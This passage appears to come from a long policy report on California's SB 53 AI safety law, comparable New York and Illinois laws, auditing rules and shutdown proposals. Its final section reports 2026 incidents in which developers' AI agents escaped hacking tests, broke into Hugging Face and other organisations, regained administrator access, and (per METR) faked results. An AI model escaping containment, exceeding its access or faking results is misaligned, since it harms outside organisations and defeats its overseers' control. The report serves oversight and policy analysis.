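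Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the Office. A company can use a model for months before releasing it, and it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model during that time, so these summaries may be the only information about the model that leaves the company.

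The public will see very little of the incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law because they might contain information that endangers people or hampers the response to an incident. From 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report that aggregates information about the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out the companies' names. If the law covers only a few companies and few incidents qualify, the report will be hard to make both anonymous and informative.

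Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The Office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

### Employees and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a concern, or make them sign contracts that forbid it, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

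SB 53 would probably protect the two Alder biologists who wanted another month to work on Heron if a similar dispute arose over Egret, since testing for biological risk was their job. They could go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but the law wouldn't protect them if they went to a newspaper. As a large developer, Alder would also need an anonymous internal channel, and would have to tell the biologists every month what it was doing about their complaint. If Alder dismissed them and they showed that their report had contributed to the dismissal, Alder would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

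A large frontier developer that breaks the publishing or reporting rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention such developers.

A $1 million fine is less than 1% of the $150 million Alder spent on computing for Egret, so it is unlikely to change a decision about whether to release a major model. Alder might worry more about the publicity, or about what a court case would reveal.

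### What the legislature removed in 2025

In July 2025, Wiener agreed to amendments that made the bill considerably stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes the text with those amendments. By September, the bill had lost most of the additions and several duties that predated them.

| July 2025 | As enacted |
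|---|---|
| A yearly audit by an independent third party, from 2030 | No audit |
| Protection for contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Protection for certain employees only |
| Large developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use | They send summaries to the state in confidence |
| They publish the results of risk assessments and the reasoning behind a release | They publish summaries of the assessments and results |
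| They say how far outsiders could reproduce their tests | No such duty |
| They report any theft of weights | Frontier developers report it if it results in death or injury |
| They report the first time a model crosses one of their danger thresholds | No such duty |
| Fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | Fines of up to $1 million |
| A developer is large if its revenue exceeds $100 million | A developer is large if its revenue exceeds $500 million |

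A second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the 11 September hearing, says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The official summaries of successive versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), show that the recipient of incident reports also changed from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services.

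Removing the audits weakened "trust but verify" more than any other change. In July the committee had compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The audits would have checked whether a developer followed its plan. They would also have checked whether the plan was clear enough for anyone to tell, which would have discouraged vague promises. Opponents reasonably argued that there were too few qualified auditors, but the committee had already allowed for this by delaying the requirement until 2030.

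Contractors matter because companies often hire outsiders to try to make a model misbehave. The July text would have protected an outside virologist who tested Egret for Alder, but, as the committee points out, the final text does not protect outside testers and auditors.

The duty to report a model's first crossing of a danger threshold resembled the first request Ball and Kokotajlo made in 2024, except that the report would have gone to the attorney general, not the public. The report would have given the state early warning. Under the final law, the state may still learn about the model from the internal-use summaries. Otherwise, it will normally find out on the day of release, when everyone else does.

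The final law is stricter in one respect than the July version of the bill, which placed no duties on a developer with revenue below the threshold, however large its model. Such a developer must now publish the basic transparency report and report incidents.

### How the law treats open-weight models

SB 53 has no exemption for open models, whereas the EU waives some duties for openly licensed models below its systemic-risk threshold. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights makes a model available for all of these purposes, so by the day of release an open-weight developer must publish the same transparency report as a company that sells access through a website.

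Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Alder could let a government institute test Egret, or lend the weights to selected researchers, before it had written its report. This suits the staged releases that Özcan's and Tse's groups recommend. A company would have trouble defending a public release as an evaluation if the licence let anyone build products with the model.

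The definition works less well for a company that offers a model as an online service and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A developer must report when it deploys a "new" frontier model or a substantially modified one. If Alder had sold access to Egret for three months before publishing the weights, it could argue that the model was no longer new and that publishing the same weights did not modify it. The only report might then describe Egret with Alder's filters on. The state could reply that publishing the weights is a separate deployment with different risks, and the law's text does not settle which reading is correct.

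SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The July draft would only have required large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the model copies they owned and controlled, and the committee explained that this did not apply to open-weight models. The final text doesn't mention shutdown. It requires developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them decide whether the response includes shutting a model down.

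After a release, an open-weight developer will probably have few incidents to report. Downloading published weights isn't unauthorised, and Alder doesn't monitor other people's copies of Egret, so those copies can't deceive its monitoring. If someone used Egret to cause a catastrophe, Alder would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. But Alder can't see what people do with their copies, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep watch, so it might learn of the catastrophe from the news. It is also unclear whether a version that someone else has fine-tuned still counts as one of Alder's models.

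SB 53 doesn't forbid any release. Alder could report that Egret gives dangerous answers and publish the weights the same day. It would break the law only if its framework ruled this out, and it could change the framework first. On a literal reading, it would then have 30 days to publish the change, and thousands of people could download Egret in that time.

### Four developers under SB 53

The law has very different effects on four developers, all invented:

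- Birch sells access to a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its revenue last year was $4 billion.
- Alder publishes the weights of Egret, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its revenue was $800 million.
- Cedar is a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and spent some of it on a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It publishes the weights, but its revenue was only $60 million.
- Hazel is a small non-profit that publishes its weights, data and code, as Ai2 does. Its largest model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the threshold.

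| | Birch | Alder | Cedar | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a frontier AI framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Describes how it secures unreleased weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes a basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishes summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reports critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends the state summaries on internal use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
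| Must publish weights, training data or code | No | No | No | No |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million | None | None |

Birch and Alder have identical duties under SB 53. The law doesn't reduce Alder's duties for letting outsiders test Egret or add to Birch's for keeping its weights secret. This is defensible, because SB 53 is meant to reveal what a developer knew before release, and publishing weights doesn't reveal that.

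Alder still has to describe how it protects Egret's weights until it publishes them. The protection matters because Alder might discover during testing that Egret is too dangerous to release, and if someone had already stolen the weights, Alder could no longer control who has them.

SB 53 is weakest in Cedar's case. Cedar can publish the weights of a model almost as large as Egret with a page listing the model's supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk or say whether it did. If Cedar's revenue passes $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer the following year, but it can't recall weights it has already published. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further laws may then be needed.

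SB 53 requires nothing of Hazel, which already gives open-source advocates everything they want. Safety researchers can study its models more thoroughly than anyone else's. If Hazel makes its models available to Californians, AB 2013 still requires it to publish a summary of its training data, which should be easy because it has already published the data itself.

### What safety advocates thought of the result

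Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Assembly committee's September list of supporters also includes Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research (which studies how to keep AI systems under control), several trade unions and Anthropic. In their letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, the sponsors argue that companies were managing these risks without being required to tell the public how. They describe the bill's requirements as "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

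That was meant to reassure opponents, but it is also a fair criticism of the law. Of the four things Ball and Kokotajlo asked for in 2024, SB 53 delivers protection for some employees and a rough equivalent of published safety cases. It doesn't require companies to announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, or to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Safety advocates did gain a penalty they had lacked, for companies that publish a safety plan and then ignore it.

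Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. It also warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it already published most of what the bill required and some competitors did not. Its argument is still a good one, because a company that reports its own dangerous test results looks worse than a rival that doesn't, unless the law requires both to report.

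### What the trade associations objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also didn't want to justify redactions and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the reports on internal use.

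They mainly objected that the bill set duties by the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model, citing DeepSeek and the California Report's warning about small companies. The point is correct, as Cedar shows. But acting on it would have put full safety duties on small developers, many of which publish weights, so open-source advocates would not obviously have welcomed the change.

The recorded opposition's objection about open-source models is also in this letter. The associations wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties do not cover models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. The final text contains no such sentence. Because SB 53 has no duty of care, the omission matters much less than it would have under SB 1047, and mainly affects which incidents a developer must report.

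### What open-source developers got

SB 53 avoids most of what Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to in their four complaints about SB 1047 in August 2024. It doesn't require developers to give any assurance that a model is safe, or to certify what other people's modified versions will do. The state cannot change the computing threshold without a vote of the legislature. The fourth complaint was about the definition of open source, a term SB 53 doesn't define because it doesn't treat open models separately.

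The committee's September list of supporters and opponents includes none of these organisations, nor the AI Alliance or the Open Source Initiative. Their absence doesn't show that they approved of the bill. They may have been satisfied with it, busy with something else, or content to comment elsewhere. The list does show that none of them registered with the committee as opponents of a bill made up almost entirely of disclosure duties.

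SB 53 keeps CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the three organisations had praised in SB 1047. In his July announcement, Wiener promised free or cheap computing for start-ups and academic researchers. This would help people who are free to modify a model but can't afford the hardware. It would also help safety research, because academics could test large open-weight models themselves instead of relying on a developer's summary.

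However, SB 53 only creates a consortium to plan the cluster. Its 14 members, drawn from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field, have until 1 January 2027 to deliver the plan. They must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources and recommend how to choose the users. The University of California, which supported the bill, would host the cluster if possible. This part of the law, including the consortium, takes effect only when the legislature funds it.

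## SB 53 in its first year, and the laws of New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not following its own plan. California does not seem to have fined anyone under the law so far. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with stricter rules on incident reports and audits. California has begun to regulate AI auditors but doesn't yet require any developer to hire one.

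The public can't tell how many incidents developers reported to the state in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The published frameworks, and one dispute about them, are therefore the best evidence of how the law works.

### What Anthropic published

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers hacking, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses tiers to judge how capable a model is in each area, and describes the company's precautions and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

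Anthropic has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from the frontier AI framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. The policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Having two documents is practical because the framework also has to satisfy other regulators, but it lets Anthropic decide which of its promises the state can enforce. Anthropic can apparently still drop a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

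Anthropic says the law ensures that developers can't "quietly" abandon their commitments later. They can still abandon them if they publish the change and their reasons.

Tse and colleagues recommend that frameworks treat open release differently, but SB 53 does not require this. Alder, the invented company that publishes its weights, could copy the thresholds of a company that keeps its weights private, and its framework would still satisfy the law.

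### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's main safety commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity, meaning that it might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

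The framework requires safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

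OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". It said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the system card released with the model, OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability, though it admits that it has no definitive way to measure it.

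Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the new model.

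This last point seems right. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, so OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy there and published its reasons. Explaining the condition in a system card on the day of release does not amount to changing the framework. A court would have to decide whether the original text already supported OpenAI's reading, and none seems to have considered the question.

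The Midas Project based its complaint on a comparison of what OpenAI had promised with what it reported, so it did not need the model's weights. Safety advocates had hoped people would use these documents this way. But comparing them could not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. Customers could test the model themselves, but they could not examine the internal judgements OpenAI relied on.

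Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But OpenAI's promise was at least specific enough to check. If Alder wrote that it would add safeguards "where appropriate" to a model that gave too many useful answers about viruses, no watchdog could show that it had broken its promise.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

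### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter and apparently under different laws. The case centres on an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

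SB 53 does not clearly cover the attack, though the second allegation sounds like a breach of that law. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt. The attack might still qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The governor's office evidently saw a gap. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September asking experts to consider adding such attacks to the definition.

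The older laws also allow remedies that SB 53 does not. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger.

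Much of the case is about disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

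No court has yet tested either account. If the state's account is accurate, the attorney general had trouble getting unredacted documents even with a subpoena, so it matters more that SB 53 has no clause entitling him to them.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 consists almost entirely of disclosure duties, and this change would add a duty to control models. Unlike SB 1047's original shutdown requirement, the new duty would apply while the model was still on the developer's computers, so an open-weight developer could comply as easily as a closed one.

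### Employees whom the law leaves out

Staff often know about a problem before any report mentions it. Winshell (2025) reports in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Suppose an engineer who maintains Alder's computers notices that somebody has switched off the monitoring on a test of Egret, the company's trillion-weight open model. SB 53 would probably not protect her from retaliation if she reported it, because managing risk isn't part of her job. It would protect the two biologists who test Alder's models. "Illusion" is therefore a fair word for the protection most Alder employees have, though too strong for the biologists' protection.

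In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended protecting contractors and former employees too. This would restore some of the protections the legislature removed in 2025, but it wouldn't help the engineer, a current employee whose job the law doesn't cover.

### The Carnegie report

Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, also led *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out the report's ideas. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the study on 10 November 2026. One of the study's 13 writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

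Ziosi and her co-authors see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Lawmakers may lock in a bad policy if they act too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They expect government bodies to do the verifying in "trust but verify", and say three choices will affect how well this works: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort through information about incidents.

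The first year gives some idea of why each choice matters. Because coverage depends on revenue, most of SB 53's duties still don't apply to a company like Cedar, the invented start-up with $2 billion from investors and few customers. A more detailed framework might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about a condition that OpenAI explained outside its framework. If California's definition of an incident had included every loss of control, OpenAI alone might have filed more than 80 reports, and officials would have needed some way to find the few that called for immediate action.

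SB 53's weak point is verification. The law gives state officials incident reports to review and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't give anyone in government the right to test a model. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a critical first step, and they both expect and want more steps to follow.

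### What New York and Illinois added

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG (2026), all three states require developers of powerful models to publish information about their safety protocols and to report critical incidents to the state. The later laws add to this:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
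|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical incidents reported to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Main addition to California's approach | – | A state oversight office | Yearly audits |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the same as the one in SB 1047. Illinois's audits resemble those that SB 1047 would have required and that the California legislature dropped from SB 53 in 2025. Developers who avoided these duties in California will therefore have to meet them elsewhere. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set that moves American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act.

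A shorter deadline is more useful for closed models than for open ones. If a company tells New York on the third day that its closed model is helping people attack hospitals, officials can warn other hospitals, and the company can block the requests or switch the model off. If the model is Egret, officials can still warn hospitals, but the company can't stop people from using the model.

KPMG suggests that the three states' laws may become a national standard in practice, since there is no federal one. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI and establish a uniform national policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

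### California's rules for auditors

In February, Senator Wiener said that compulsory audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor Newsom took a step in that direction on 9 September 2026, when he signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models.

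Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet the requirements of state law. Newsom has since brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. If a biologist responsible for Alder's virology tests left in June to join an auditing firm, the firm couldn't assign her to audit those tests until the following June.

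Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but one gives them an incentive to do so, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability if a model causes harm. This may persuade companies to accept outside audits, but it also gives them a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

The independence rules still let companies choose and pay their auditors, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, raises this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR has let companies redact their answers to its questionnaire, which suggests how that pressure can affect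 auditors.

### What Newsom's experts proposed

On 18 November Newsom published the recommendations of his panel, whose members include Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they want California to:

- set its own standards for safety, security and transparency, and require independent auditors to test models;
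- license the auditors, and consider having state officials assign them to companies;
- cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- require developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

State-assigned auditors would best address Saurous's worry, because a company couldn't punish a critical auditor by hiring another the next year. State standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that an auditor might find only that a company had faithfully followed a poor plan.

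The shutdown proposal brings back the dispute over SB 1047. The panel's plan would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect while a court reviewed it. Legislators would again have to decide whether the developer must also halt copies that other people have downloaded. They could limit the requirement to copies the developer controls, as Wiener did in 2024.

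None of this is law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Whether audits can replace public access

Open-source advocates have long argued that outsiders should be able to check a developer's claims. Audits would make more of this possible for closed models, since a good auditor could see things the public never has. At Alder, the auditor could read the 200 virology questions, run them on the version of Heron that had not yet been trained to refuse, and ask the two biologists why they had wanted another month.

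But an auditor can't replace the public, because she examines what the law or her contract requires and may lack the right expertise. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for test questions in Ai2's training data without being hired to, and an auditor checking Ai2's compliance with state law would have had no reason to look there. Outside researchers can also disagree with each other in public, whereas a company may have only one auditor.

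UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the panel's plan, auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then see what a company had removed from its published documents, but the public would still see only the redacted versions, much as in the EU.

So far, no state has treated audits as a reason for companies to publish less. Illinois requires both audits and published protocols, and the California panel wants state transparency standards alongside mandatory testing. Open-source advocates would have more reason to object if companies argued that a private audit made public documents, or outside research on their models, unnecessary.

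With open-weight models, audits and public access are useful at different times. An auditor can examine Egret before release, while Alder can still decide to withhold the weights, and everyone else can examine it afterwards. The panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for but that hasn't been built. Academics who can't afford to run a model as large as Egret might then be able to check the auditor's work.

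## The 2026 agent incidents: what the developers disclosed and when

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, models that can run commands on a computer without supervision, had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google later acknowledged similar breaches. Outsiders could not observe OpenAI's tests, so they depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose. According to California's Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

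### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research prototype that it says it never meant to release. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents using the internet without permission |
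| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server that supplies software. It takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
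| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI. Nobody connects it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the incident, including events since May, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

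Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the break-in began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, rounds this up. For most of that time OpenAI did not know it was responsible, and it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. It then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have worked out who was responsible by itself.

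Some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents get onto the internet by 26 May, but the public didn't hear about it until ten weeks later. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the agents' activity meant. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

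Before the attack, OpenAI reported a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. The report helped JFrog fix the software but gave Hugging Face no warning. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had been using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

OpenAI released further details in stages. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. A Modal Labs executive confirmed the same day that one of Modal's customers was affected. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported, from an unnamed source, that the affected system belonged to the project behind the test OpenAI had been running. OpenAI's August report names Modal but calls another of the affected companies only "Organization 1".

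The 28 July update also said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July, agents running on a relative of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, regained administrator access to a server inside OpenAI. The July statement was accurate because it concerned only Hugging Face, but it would have reassured readers more than the full facts justified.

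### What the August reports answered

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

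A month earlier, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had listed questions that OpenAI's first statement left open. The two reports answered many of them, but the outsiders could check only some of the answers:

| Question | Answer in August | Did the outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What had OpenAI told the agents to do? | Solve hacking tasks, using one specified flaw in each | Yes |
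| How did the main model differ from those on sale? | It was a prototype, running without the usual safeguards | Partly |
| Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before? | Yes, since May | Hardly. They saw one transcript from June |
| How long did OpenAI take to notice? | Its alert came eight days after the break-in began | No |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | OpenAI says some controls needed strengthening | No |

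The investigators had much better access than METR had got with its questionnaire. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the channel the agents had used to communicate. METR and Redwood took no payment.

The investigators could also partly check whether the data was complete. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out. OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200, including some from the first set. It had selected these with a simple search for any agent that used the channel. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

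However, OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out May and the alert of 19 July. The agreed terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how well the company had investigated and fixed it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of most of the timeline above. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the report was good but barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation, and that what the company knew and when was still an open question.

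OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One redaction they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

The investigators could not question that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They noticed no lies from it but say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

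### What the weights would have shown

If OpenAI had published the weights of both models, researchers could have put the models in a similar test environment and counted how often they tried to get out. They could also have studied whether the models would do something worse under other circumstances, a question that the investigators' terms excluded.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. For the worst cases, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Open-source advocates want everyone to have much the same access.

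Nobody could have learned from the weights that somebody at OpenAI noticed a problem on 26 May, or that on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June, because weights don't record what employees saw or decided. A researcher who found the same tendency in a published model would not know that it had already led to an attack on a real company.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about the prototype itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company moved the weights to restricted storage rather than publishing them, as most safety advocates would want for a model that had just broken into another company.

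### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It warned that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not mean they had nothing to report.

On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted it. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI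 law it once fought*.

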